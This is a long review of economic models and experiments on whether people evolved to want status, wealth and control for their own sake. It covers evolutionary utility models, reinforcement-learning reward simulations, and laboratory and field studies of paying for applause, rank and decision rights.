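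Suppose that conditions change so that rank adds only 0.01 to the chance of success, and that the man in the example knows this. He still has the inherited liking of 0.04, so he competes even when doing so lowers his chance of success by up to 0.05, before counting the gain from rank. He ends up worse off whenever it lowers that chance by more than 0.01. He is not acting on a false belief, and neither are people who use contraception when they have sex. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which people have good reason to resist now that starvation is less likely. They also think that a strong urge can contain useful information about what worked in the past, so a sensible person would not ignore urges altogether.

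### Lasting facts and local facts

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, treat the same problem as a division of knowledge. They compare Nature to an employer who designs the utility function of a worker, the individual. Inherited traits can reflect facts that held for thousands of generations, such as the value of fatty food, but only a living individual can find out where the food is today.

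If individuals were also born knowing the lasting facts, their utility could equal fitness. But nobody is born knowing that children do better when their parents have compatible immune systems; compatible partners seem to smell good to each other instead. A utility function could also, in principle, prescribe the right act for every circumstance, but the individual would then be an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Rayo and Robson argue that an animal able to draw its own conclusions is probably more efficient.

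In the remaining arrangement, selection fixes a utility function that reflects the lasting facts, and the individual maximizes it in the light of local facts. They prove, under certain conditions, that this can lead to the best choice that both kinds of information allow. The utility function that achieves it has two parts:

utility = fitness + a term that depends on the act and the lasting facts

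They also prove that fitness alone would almost never be enough. The individual will sometimes give up expected offspring for more food, because the food has value in the second part.

The weight on the second part depends on how precise the inherited information is compared with the local information. Suppose a person must decide how many hours a day, *x*, to spend on gaining status. Fitness falls with the square of the distance between *x* and the best number of hours, which is *s* according to the experience of past generations and *t* according to local signs. In a standard version of the model, the utility function is fitness − *w*(*x* − *s*)², where *w* is the precision of the inherited information divided by the precision of the local information. If *s* is 4 hours, *t* is 1 hour and the two are equally precise, then *w* is 1 and the person chooses 2.5 hours. If the inherited information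 is three times as precise, *w* is 3 and the person chooses 3.25 hours. If it is worthless, *w* is 0 and the person follows only the local signs.

Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger over the whole trip because the hiker has to cross so many of them, but polar bears are more frightening. People can inherit a strong fear of large carnivores because they seldom have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave that decision to the person standing on the bank.

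The model awkwardly keeps fitness as part of utility, though people show little sign of pursuing it. Rayo and Robson point out that this way of splitting utility is not the only one. Fitness itself depends on acts and circumstances, so one could rewrite the whole function in those terms without mentioning offspring. The model therefore doesn't require anyone to care about descendants as such.

A 2014 version of their paper makes a stronger claim about ignorance. According to its abstract, which Korb and Brumley quote, the evolved preference for an outcome is "determined by the individual's degree of ignorance regarding its significance", not, as people commonly think, by how much the outcome contributes to fitness. Korb and Brumley object that the two could easily go together. If people underestimate both the benefits of good acts and the harm done by bad ones, selection would make the good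 acts attractive and the bad ones repellent. The objection is correct, but it applies less to Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Korb and Brumley also criticise, because Samuelson and Swinkels had written that an option with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility.

Rayo and Robson treat status and wealth differently. They distinguish things people want as ends from those they want as means, and they cite a list of ends that includes prestige, food, sex, warmth and a good view. Money is their main example of something that is only a means from the individual's point of view. They note that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham counted wealth among the simple pleasures, but defended this by pointing to what money can buy.

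They assume this classification rather than derive it from the model, though it fits the model because coins are so recent. But their utility function is fixed at birth, so the model can neither include nor rule out an end that someone acquires by growing up with money. Their section on status doesn't explain prestige either. It derives a penalty for choosing differently from another person, whose choice may reveal something useful about the environment. That is closer to conformity than to a desire for admiration, though it has something in common with other models of why people compare what they have with what others have.

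### Learning when children are few

Learning provides another reason to want a means for its own sake. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001) models individuals who face a bandit problem, named after slot machines. They choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they don't know, and they can learn about an option only by trying it.

A woman in an unfamiliar region may have to find out which of two roots is the better food. If she could learn only from how many of her children survived, she would have a handful of results in her life, all affected by disease and luck. If she likes the taste of the nutrients she needs, she gets a result from every meal. Liking intermediate goals therefore reduces the small-sample problem that Samuelson and Swinkels find in Robson's model.

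Robson showed that individuals whose utility from each outcome reflects its expected offspring can adapt quickly to payoffs of any kind, using a simple rule of thumb without beliefs about probabilities. He also showed that any rule that is best for all possible payoffs must lead to the same choices as that utility function. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objected that Robson ignores several relevant ideas from other evolutionary work when explaining how such utility functions evolved, and that taking those ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

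The small-sample argument plausibly explains why people want status. Nobody could discover by trial and error that a good reputation leads to more surviving grandchildren, but people learn within minutes whether a joke or a gift has earned approval. Someone who enjoyed approval could therefore learn what earns it in a new group without inheriting any knowledge of that group's customs.

### Simulations of agents with different rewards

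Computer scientists have tested similar ideas on learning programs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that lead to more reward, a number that its designer normally specifies. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated this reward from fitness. They scored each simulated agent's life by a measure of fitness, but the agent learned only from its reward. They then searched thousands of ways of assigning rewards for the one that led to the highest average fitness.

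One of their worlds is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each agent lives for 75,000 time steps and gains a point of fitness whenever it eats. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners that hold food and water vary between agents' lives.

Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised an agent slightly for being hungry and 0.04 more for being hungry and thirsty at once. Every function that did better than the best function that rewarded only eating included some penalty of this kind. The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty drank often and ate too little.

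In a second world the food is in two boxes, and an agent must open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the prey escapes. Here the search covered 54,000 reward functions. In one version no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave hungry agents more reward when they opened a box than when they did not. Agents with this reward played with the boxes throughout the first half of their lives, when this was useless, and were ready to exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. In both versions the best agents ran back and forth between the two boxes, while those rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one.

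In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues later added a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches that worm's location. It plans its moves in advance but wrongly assumes that what it sees at each moment is all it needs to know, so it expects food where it last found some. Singh, Lewis and colleagues measured how many worms the agent ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 simulated environments.

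| What the agent found rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.086 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.51 |
| Eating, and actions it had not taken recently in the same place | 408.70 |

An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and did much worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function mostly rewarded curiosity, with a weight of 0.989 on actions the agent had not taken recently and only 0.147 on eating. An agent with this reward function got far more food than the one rewarded only for eating.

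The search always included reward functions based only on fitness, so the best reward function could not have done worse than those. The simulations show how large the advantage can be and which means become rewarding. Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the agents' limitations. An agent rewarded only for fitness would end up maximizing it if the agent lived long enough in a stable world and its learning method were certain to reach the best behaviour. This explanation agrees with the result on foresight, and it would apply equally to an artificial agent that a designer wanted to succeed at some task.

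The simulations also separate what selection builds in from what an individual learns. Water is useful in every life, so the search builds a reward for it into the agent. The water's location changes between lives, so each agent has to learn how to reach it.

Learning also gives value to the steps that lead to a reward, so some ends might arise this way within a lifetime. But Singh and colleagues report that in animal experiments, these learned rewards lose their effect unless the original reward keeps following them, while the opportunity to explore stays rewarding on its own. If the same were true of people, an interest in status that lasted for years without any benefit would look more like a drive than an acquired end. Allport claimed that human motives often do last without the original reward, so the question needs evidence from people.

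### Why the models cannot settle the case of status and wealth

These models show what selection would favour under certain conditions, but not that those conditions held for status or wealth in human ancestors. Applying the formula would require knowing how much rank added to reproductive success when people were undecided about competing, and how much they thought it added, but nobody has measured either.

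Even if rank did help, and people underestimated how much, selection might have attached the utility to something else. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a person who likes sex, and knows what behaviour leads to it, needs no separate liking for courtship. Similarly, if ancestral people already liked sex, food and the company of their children, and understood that a man with high status got more of all three, status could have remained a means. A separate desire for status would have been useful only if it brought benefits that people couldn't trace to it, or that arrived too late for them to make the connection.

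People could plausibly be either bad or good at foreseeing what status will bring them. Help in a famine twenty years later is hard to foresee. But people constantly watch and talk about each other, so they may be unusually good at seeing what a reputation brings. Samuelson and Swinkels lean slightly toward this second view in two footnotes. In one, they suggest that a hunter may understand the social structure of his group better than the risks of the hunt. In the other, they mention social status as something people invest in partly for sexual opportunities, and suggest that selection leaves people fairly free to act on their own beliefs about social matters. Both remarks point to a smaller built-in utility for status, though neither is a result of the model.

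The models also make it easy to reason backwards, from what people want to how well they foresee consequences. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude from people's liking for sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits. That is reasonable for sex, because hardly anyone doubts that people want it for itself. The same inference for status would assume that people want it for itself, which is the claim in dispute. The formula fits either answer, since a desire for status would indicate poor foresight and its absence good foresight.

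The simulations don't settle the question either. The researchers chose which features of the world a reward could depend on, such as thirst or a half-open box. Each agent was alone, so a reward for status could not have emerged, however useful it might be in a group.

Wealth raises a further difficulty, because a liking for stored goods would have helped some ancestral groups but harmed those that moved often, for whom the goods were a burden. By Rayo and Robson's reasoning, individuals would do better to judge from local conditions whether to store goods than to have an evolved liking for them.

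## Models of why evolved desires are relative and reset after success

People's satisfaction with what they have seems to fade with time and to depend on what others have. They get used to a higher income, and many mind earning less than their neighbours. Economists say that someone has a positional concern if they care how much they have relative to others, apart from how much they have. The models above include neither effect, because they give a built-in desire a fixed strength. The man who values rank at 0.04 gets that much from it whether he won it yesterday or ten years ago, and whatever his friends have.

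Some models explain these patterns as inherited features of how the brain rewards people. In others, people compete for relative wealth without any inherited taste for it, because being richer than others gets them things they want.

### Why limited feelings need a moving standard

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007; draft circulated in 2005) treats happiness as a tool for ranking choices. A hunter chooses the plan, such as which direction to walk, that gives him the highest expected happiness. His plan and luck determine how much he brings home, which determines how happy he is.

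His happiness is limited in two ways as a guide to choosing plans. It has a maximum and a minimum, set to 1 and 0 in the model, because the brain is finite. He also can't tell two plans apart when their expected happiness is nearly the same. Neither limit would matter alone. If happiness had no maximum, selection could make it rise so steeply with the catch that he would feel every difference, and if he could feel tiny differences, any happiness that rose with the catch would lead him to the best plan. With both limits, happiness can rise steeply only over a narrow range of catches, so that range should be where it helps him choose between plans.

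Rayo and Becker prove that happiness should ideally jump from 0 when the catch falls below a standard to 1 when it reaches it. As the smallest difference a person can feel shrinks, the standard approaches the average catch from their best plan. Catches above the standard are more likely under the best plan than under a slightly worse one, and catches below it are less likely, so a jump at the standard makes the difference in average happiness between the two plans as large as possible. If extreme feelings harm the body, the jump becomes a smooth S-shaped curve that can still be steepest at the standard.

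As an invented example, suppose a hunter's best plan brings in 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5 due to luck. He cannot feel a difference in expected happiness of 0.05 or less. He then finds a better hunting ground, where his best plan averages 20 units. The table gives the largest average loss he would fail to notice if he chose a worse plan.

| How happiness depends on the catch | Best plan averages 10 | Best plan averages 20 |
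|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly between 0 and 40 units | About 2 units | About 2 units |
| Jumps at 10 units | 0.6 units | 2.7 units |
| Jumps at 20 units | Any loss | 0.6 units |

With the jump at 10, he is happy on 50% of days on the old ground if he follows the best plan and on 42% if he follows one that averages 9 units, a difference he can feel. If he kept the same standard on the new ground, he would be happy on 98% of days with the best plan and 96% with one that averages 19, and he would not notice which was better. Moving the standard to 20 lets him tell which plan is better again, but he is then happy on only half of his days, as before, even though he eats twice as well.

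The standard should be the best available forecast of what he can catch. If good and bad conditions tend to last, yesterday's catch may be the best forecast, and he is pleased only when he beats it. If earlier days also help predict today's catch, the standard is an average over many days and changes more slowly.

Other hunters' catches help show whether a hunter planned well, because they all hunt in the same weather. A catch of 15 units suggests a poor plan if everyone else brought home 25. Rayo and Becker compare this to a firm that pays workers according to their performance relative to colleagues, which removes the effect of shared luck on their pay. The hunter therefore compares himself with his peers even if he gains nothing by beating them.

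When both kinds of information matter, his standard in a simple case is his own last catch plus the change in the others' average. Suppose he caught 10 units last time and the others averaged 12. If the others now average 22, his standard rises to 20, and another catch of 10 makes him unhappy. If everyone's catch then stays the same, his standard falls back to 10, so a catch of 10 no longer makes him unhappy, even though he is still 12 units behind the others' average.

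This last result does not fit well with a desire for high rank, because people in the model want to gain on others, but a long-standing low position stops hurting them. The model does explain why a drive for wealth might have no built-in limit, since each lasting success raises the standard for the next. But Rayo and Becker assume which outcomes bring happiness, writing only that the goals that favoured reproduction "presumably included wealth, health, and sex", along with the well-being of friends and kin. The hunter also does not need anyone's admiration, so the model explains little about status.

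### Other people's consumption as a guide

In Samuelson's (2004) model, from *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, selection also makes people's satisfaction depend on what others consume because people know too little about their environment. As Rayo and Becker describe it, the result is imitation, which is useful when people do not know how much they should consume.

For example, a newcomer to a valley may not know how long the winters last. If her neighbours eat freely in autumn, she can probably do the same safely, and if they store most of their food, she should probably store most of hers. A dislike of differing from them would lead her to the right choice without her working out the reason. This dislike resembles the penalty for choosing differently that Rayo and Robson derived. It explains why people keep up with their neighbours better than it explains why they try to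 get ahead of them.

### Why people do not foresee the reset

Someone who foresees that his standard will adjust may see no reason to seek better conditions. Suppose the hunter can stay where he averages 10 units or spend a hard week moving to where he averages 20. Once his standard adjusts, he will be happy on half of his days in either place. If he foresaw this and cared only about being happy, he would not move. If he judges the new ground by his present standard, he expects to be happy there on 98% of days, so he moves.

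Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that selection would favour overestimating how much success and failure affect our satisfaction. They begin with a 1998 study by Schkade and Kahneman, who found that people expected to be happier in California but that people living there were no happier than anyone else. Psychologists call the satisfaction that guides a choice decision utility, and the satisfaction people get afterwards experienced utility. In Robson and Samuelson's model, the two differ because decision utility has to lead the individual to a good choice now, while experienced utility has to guide the next choice and so adjusts to whatever the first one brought. The individual therefore expects successes to feel better, and failures worse, than they do on average.

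They also give a case in which foresight distorts a choice without removing all reason to choose. An investment of size *x*, between 0 and 1, costs *x*² now and brings a gain of 2*x* later. Suppose each unit lost now also causes the loss of another later. The total effect on fitness is 2*x* − 2*x*², which is highest when *x* is one half. Someone who foresees the reset knows that the early loss will lower the later standard by the same amount and so won't affect later satisfaction. This person ignores the cost, sets *x* at 1 and gets no net gain.

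Robson and Samuelson therefore predict that people trained to anticipate their later satisfaction would seem more patient, but they report no test. They also see little reason to treat experienced utility as the true measure of how well someone is doing. If people wanted wealth only as a means to lasting happiness, those who became rich and felt no better should tend to lose interest in getting richer. An inherited desire need not weaken after such disappointment, because in their model the false expectation is part of how the desire motivates people.

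### Competing for rank without a taste for it

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, start from the fact that markets do not allocate everything people want. Their examples in a 1991 version of the paper include an attractive spouse, a respectful audience and a good place in church or at the dinner table. They use "status" to mean whatever ranking determines who gets these things. People in their model don't care about the ranking itself and don't need to admire anyone.

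The main example is marriage. Equally rich fathers decide how much to leave their sons. The women their sons might marry differ in a quality that every man values and money cannot buy. Each woman prefers the richest suitor, because couples share what they consume. If every father saved the same amount, any one of them could get his son the most desired match by saving very slightly more. The fathers therefore end up saving different amounts, with the better matches only just making up for the extra sacrifice.

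If fathers have logarithmic utility and give their sons' welfare half the weight of their own consumption, the equations of Cole and colleagues imply that each would save 33% of his output if there were no competition over sons' matches. When fathers do compete, the one whose son makes the least desired match still saves 33%, but the father in the middle saves 62% and the one at the top saves 73%. All the fathers end up equally well off, so the one at the top is no better off than if he had not competed.

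The same people might strive much less under another social rule. Suppose sons inherit their fathers' rank, and a family that marries outside its rank loses it. Fathers then have no extra reason to save. Cole and colleagues show that such an aristocratic rule can last if, among other conditions, families care enough about their descendants and wealth is spread widely enough among the lower ranks. Otherwise a rich man of low rank could offer a woman enough wealth to make up for her son's loss of rank. Two societies could therefore differ greatly in how hard people pursue wealth even if their members ultimately wanted the same things.

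### When the models predict different behaviour

Cole and colleagues' later paper, *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (1995), acknowledges that the direct predictions of their approach need not differ from those of a model in which people simply like being richer than others. For example, if a clerk starts working late after a colleague gets a raise, his hours don't show why. The raise may have changed the standard by which he judges his own pay, or he may be worried that the colleague will now seem a better match to someone he hopes to marry.

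The predictions differ when rank brings no benefit. In the 1995 model, women choose how hard to work, and those who produce most marry the richest men. In one simple case, this competition doubles the effort of every woman who can produce anything. If all the men were equally rich, a woman's rank would not affect her marriage, and she would work half as hard. Cole and colleagues note that relative wealth would not matter to people in their model if everything they cared about had a price.

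An inherited habit of comparison would not disappear so easily. Rayo and Becker derive it for ancestral conditions, but it could still affect how people feel about their results where comparison no longer tells them anything useful. The models also differ in how long comparison matters. Rayo and Becker's hunter gets used to neighbours who have long been richer, whereas people in Cole and colleagues' model have reason to compete for as long as the prizes last.

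The two mechanisms could also be part of the same evolutionary history. If rank determined who married whom among human ancestors, selection might have made rank rewarding in itself. Rayo and Becker note that comparison with peers would follow directly from such an advantage. By Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, however, selection would have done this only if people tended to underestimate the advantage. Cole and colleagues might then have described an ultimate cause of what is now a drive, even if few people today calculate as their model assumes.

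### Evidence for the assumptions

The limits on happiness have some direct support. Robson and Samuelson cite Simmons and Gallistel (1994) as evidence that the brain's pleasure centres respond more to stronger electrical stimulation only up to a point. They also cite Tremblay and Schultz (1999), who found signs that the primate brain encodes rewards relative to one another. Many experiments on the senses have shown that people cannot reliably distinguish very similar stimuli. These experiments do not test the larger assumption that the same limit applies when people choose a career or a place to live.

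There is also evidence that satisfaction resets. *Hedonic Capital* lists about a dozen works on how people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. This evidence only weakly supports Rayo and Becker's model, because they built it to explain that pattern. It would be better to test their more distinctive prediction, that people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own. They suggest this prediction could help reconcile survey findings on relative income with evidence that people get used to their own income, but they do not test it.

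Rayo and Becker think habituation and comparison are probably innate, because researchers have found both in young children and in every known culture. The evidence from other cultures does not rule out the possibility that people seek rank because they calculate what it will bring them. Every society probably has some goods that people cannot buy, so Cole and colleagues would expect competition for rank everywhere. Their model requires people to understand what rank brings, which experimenters can test by offering a rank with no prize attached.

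## Experiments on whether people want status and control for their own sake

In a few experiments, most of them small, researchers have offered people applause, rank or influence that earned them no money, and measured what they gave up to get it. Many more studies look at status in ordinary life, where it brings other benefits. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed that larger literature in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental.

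### What the review counts as a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect and deference that people freely give to someone who seems able to help them reach their own goals, which distinguishes it from power. They also distinguish it from belonging, or being liked and accepted, because a group can accept all its members equally while some rank above others. Wealth can earn status, but only among people who value wealth and have less of it. In one university research group in the 1950s, status came from technical skill and was unrelated to income.

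They then set four conditions for a motive to count as fundamental. It must affect lasting well-being and health, drive a wide range of behaviour, not derive from another motive, and appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

The evidence on well-being is broad but mostly correlational. Across friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people's status predicted their well-being with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45, which is fairly strong for this kind of research. One study followed business students into their first jobs and found that their well-being rose or fell with their standing. In a sample of more than 60,000 people from 123 countries, feeling respected predicted well-being in every region. The psychologist Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those who had ranked themselves lower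 in their community were more likely to develop an infection.

People also watch status closely and react strongly when they might lose it. Observers shown photographs of two co-workers, cut out and placed on a white background, judged very accurately which one ranked higher. Across 208 stress studies, levels of the hormone cortisol rose most when others could judge participants unfavourably, usually by watching them attempt a difficult task. In a study of killings in Detroit, threats to status were the most common trigger of fatal conflicts between men, some of which began with an argument over a pool table.

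Anderson and colleagues examined whether the desire for status is universal. They found few consistent differences between men and women and similar results across countries, but they say there has been little cross-cultural research.

Most of this could also be true of something people want only as a means. Hardly anyone wants a residence permit for its own sake, for example, but migrants who have one are probably happier and healthier than those who don't. They work to keep it, and any threat to it alarms them. All this is likely true in any country.

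Only one of the conditions, that a motive must not derive from another, bears directly on whether status is a final goal. Anderson and colleagues considered only whether the desire for status derives from the need to belong, and they make a good case that it doesn't. In every study that measured both, status still predicted well-being, self-esteem or depression after the researchers controlled for social acceptance. In one set of experiments, the psychologist Mark Leary and his colleagues gave members of laboratory groups false reports of how many others had chosen them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Each report affected self-esteem separately. People also seek status in ways that don't make them better liked, such as advertising their abilities and refusing to ask for help.

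But status has many other uses, and controlling for friendship doesn't account for them. Anderson and colleagues list several, including influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources. They say these rewards give even someone who rejects evolutionary arguments a reason to expect a widespread desire for status. That reason fits the calculation explanation well. The Detroit killings don't clearly count against it either, because a man who lives where toughness earns respect may think it dangerous to be seen backing down.

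### Paying for applause

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tried to separate status from its practical uses in a two-stage contest among 80 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Each player in a group of four had 30 cards and chose how many to spend. The experimenter mixed the spent cards together and drew one, and the player who had spent it won the first stage. Only this winner entered a lottery for $20, with a chance of winning equal to the share of their 30 cards they had kept. Spending more cards therefore raised a player's chance of winning the first stage but lowered their chance in the lottery, which was one in three for someone who had spent 20.

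Forty-four students played the game in this form. The experimenters told the other 36 at the start that they would announce each first-stage winner publicly, and they encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. The table gives the average number of cards spent.

| | No announcement | Announcement and congratulations |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16.68 | 19.70 |
| Women | 15.31 | 15.25 |
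| All | 16.09 | 17.72 |

The overall difference of 1.63 cards is a little under half a standard deviation and statistically significant. All of it came from the men, who spent about three cards more when they could win applause.

The rules of the game allow us to work out what this cost them. If a player spends *x* cards and the other three spend *Y* between them, the player's chance of winning the $20 is

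*x*/(*x* + *Y*) × (30 − *x*)/30

This chance always falls once *x* exceeds 15, whatever the others do. If the others spend as much as the average student did in the applause version, the most profitable choice is about 13 cards, which earns an expected $2.23. Spending 17.72 cards earns an expected $2.05, so the average student playing for applause gave up about 18 cents.

The students who played without applause also overspent, which cost them about 9 cents by the same calculation. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning the first stage carries some status even when nobody announces it. It is at least as likely that some students misjudged the odds. Only the extra spending in the applause version is good evidence of a desire for status, and it cost the average student about 9 cents more.

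Huberman and colleagues argue that applause could not have served any later purpose, because the players separated after the game. But the players were students at the same university and might have met again. The instruction to congratulate the winner may also have suggested to some of them that winning the first stage was the point of the game. However, in a questionnaire afterwards, 42% of the students in the applause version described the trade-off between a better chance of the money and recognition from their peers, so these students seem to have understood what they were giving up.

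Huberman and colleagues published a later version in 2004. According to the 2015 review, it covered five countries, and people in all of them were willing to give up money for applause, though their willingness varied by country.

*Status Goods* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Indonesia with larger sums at stake. A bank offered some customers a platinum credit card and others the same benefits on a card that looked ordinary. About 21% of those offered the platinum card accepted it, compared with 14% for the ordinary-looking card. Customers were also more likely to use the platinum card in social settings.

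This design removes the card's practical benefits but keeps those of status. A man who pays for a client's dinner with a platinum card, for example, may hope to win a contract. A further experiment suggests that such hopes don't explain all the demand. When Bursztyn and colleagues raised people's self-esteem, their demand for status goods fell. Higher self-esteem does not make a card any less impressive to clients, so some people must have wanted it partly for how it made them feel.

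### Rank that other people cannot see

In *Rank as an Inherent Incentive*, Tran and Zeckhauser (2012) tested whether Vietnamese students taking an English course cared about their rank even when they couldn't show it to others. Students who were told their rank on practice tests did significantly better on the official international test at the end of the course than students who were not, even when they had no reliable way of communicating their rank to others. A rank known only to its holder cannot earn anyone else's respect, so wanting one would be a concern with relative position or self-image rather than a desire for status in the strict sense.

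Tran and Zeckhauser concluded that people have an inherent preference for high rank. Their result makes it unlikely that the students were working only to impress others. But students can also tell from their rank how well they have prepared compared with others, and a student who wants the certificate to get a job has good reason to study harder if she learns she is near the bottom of the class.

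Private rankings can also reduce effort. The economist Iwan Barankay ran a three-year randomized trial, *Rank Incentives*, with furniture salespeople whose pay depended only on their own sales. They sold 11% more when the company stopped telling them their rank. One likely reason is that people who ranked lower than they had expected were discouraged, which would still mean they cared about rank. Effort is therefore a poor measure of how much people want rank, because caring about it can lead them to work more or less. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* adds a complication. In an experiment with students and factory workers, ranking improved performance among those who were sufficiently tolerant of risk.

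Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, measured feelings instead of effort. They recruited students in groups of five and analysed results from 226 of them. The students rated each other's status after seeing invented personality scores. Each student was then falsely told that the group had rated him or her either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had averaged either 4 or 6. Anderson and Hildreth combined measures of mood, life satisfaction and self-esteem into a single well-being score.

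Students felt better when their own rating was high and when the others' ratings were low. Each effect accounted for about 6% of the variation in well-being. Students rated 6 felt better if the others were rated 4 than if everyone was rated 6, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). Students felt no better when everyone was rated 6 than when everyone was rated 4. Anderson and Hildreth inferred that the students cared only about being respected more than others, not about how much respect they received.

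A simpler explanation for this pattern is that the students wanted to lead. Anderson and Hildreth had told them that the ratings would help choose a leader for a later exercise. A student with a 6 among 4s could expect to lead, and one with a 4 among 6s could not. When all the ratings were equal, each student had roughly one chance in five, whether the rating was 4 or 6. Wanting to lead would therefore be enough to explain how the students felt. We would still need to explain why anyone wanted to lead a short laboratory exercise, but the reason might be a desire for control rather than respect.

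In a second study, Anderson and Hildreth asked 715 people online to choose between two imaginary groups. In one, the participant's status was 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. In the other, everyone else's status averaged 4, and the participant's status varied between versions of the question.

| Participant's status in the group where others average 4 | Share who chose that group |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
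| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
| 3.33 | 27% |

From the full set of answers, Anderson and Hildreth estimated that people gave relative and absolute status about equal weight. Some of the answers are hard to interpret. In the last row, participants would have less respect than in the first group and would still rank below the others, by almost the same ratio. More than a quarter chose this anyway, perhaps because the gap between them and the others was smaller, or out of carelessness. A quarter of people also turned down superior status when they would have given up nothing to get it. They may have disliked the idea of everyone else having less respect.

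Status was also still useful in the scenario the question described. The question's introduction explained that groups tend to follow the wishes of high-status members. When members disagree, a person with 4.5 among people with 4 should get her way more often than a person with 5 among people with 6. Someone who wanted status only to get her way would also prefer the first position.

### Influence, decisions and power

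*Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people would pay to have their advice followed. Participants played one of two advisers competing for a client who was looking for a coin hidden in one of two urns. In each round, the client chose which adviser to follow. The participant then saw a clue and gave advice, and both advisers learned where the coin was. The participant could then pay to improve their chance of being chosen in the next round. Being chosen earned the participant no money, so anyone who wanted only money should never have paid.

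The rival and the client were computer programs. Participants in the laboratory believed they were playing with people they had just met, while online participants were told nothing about who the others were. In a control experiment, participants could pay for a better chance of seeing whom the client had chosen, but not for influence.

| Experiment | What payment bought | Participants who paid at least once |
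|---|---|---|
| Online | Influence | 39 of 49 |
| Laboratory | Influence | 38 of 49 |
| Online, paying before the coin's location was known | Influence | 35 of 53 |
| Online control | Information about the client's choice | 18 of 50 |

The control makes it unlikely that people paid merely because the screen offered the option, although 18 of them did pay for information they couldn't use. The sums were tiny, since Hertz and colleagues deducted money for only ten randomly chosen rounds, at 10 cents a round online. The average participant in the first experiment paid in 12% of rounds and lost about 12 cents out of $5. In the laboratory, people paid in 25% of rounds and lost an average of about 50 pence out of £10.

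In both experiments, participants were especially likely to pay when their advice had been right and the client had ignored it. We would expect this from someone who wants recognition for being competent, but also from someone who wants the client to find the coin, because good advice can't help a client who ignores it. A wish to beat the rival could also have contributed. Hertz and colleagues describe the result as evidence that influence has intrinsic value, but their design doesn't separate these motives.

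In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) more completely removed the consequences of control. One participant could either make a decision or hand it over to another, and stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for her to hand it over. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and giving it up were equally attractive to her. Bartling and colleagues then turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and the same payments to both people, but nothing for anyone to decide, and asked her what each lottery was worth to her.

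A participant who cared only about consequences would have valued the two lotteries equally. Most participants valued the lottery that matched giving up the decision more highly, on average by about 17%, so they had been sacrificing that much to keep the decision. This method works even if participants miscalculate, because someone who is bad at judging risks should misjudge the lottery in much the same way as the original choice.

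These participants may have wanted to control the other person, or they may only have disliked being subject to someone else's decision. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, isolated the first motive. A substantial fraction of their participants accepted a lower payment in return for the right to determine what another person received, with no further benefit to themselves. Pikulina and Tergiman argue that neither confusion nor concern for the other person's payment explains this choice, and they found that the value participants placed on the right depended on how much discretion it gave.

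*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies from Europe, the United States and India on why people want power. People who experienced power as freedom from other people's influence wanted more of it, but experiencing power as influence over others did not predict wanting it. Giving people more autonomy reduced their desire for power, while giving them more influence did not.

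These findings are compatible if some people enjoy deciding what happens to others, while a larger number want power mainly so that others can't interfere with them. For the larger group, power over others is a means to autonomy, so they should lose interest in it once they are free to run their own lives. Anderson and colleagues likewise think that people differ in their desire for power, which some want strongly and others avoid, whereas nearly everyone wants status. Autonomy helps with almost any plan, but participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment paid for it even when its practical advantages were accounted for, so they seem to have valued it for its own sake too.

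### Whether subjects bring habits with them

Participants in these experiments have spent their lives in places where respect and control are useful. They may not fully believe that status is useless in the experiment, so they could still be seeking it for what it might bring them. Or they may respond out of habit, in which case the experiments might be detecting a shortcut or a learned goal that would never have formed in a world where status brought no rewards.

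Habit is a plausible explanation because the stakes are small, and few people would reconsider a lifelong rule to save 9 cents. In studies with more at stake, status tends to bring practical benefits, which makes it hard to tell whether people want it for its own sake. In one survey, seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a raise for a grander job title, but a grander title can also help someone get their next job.

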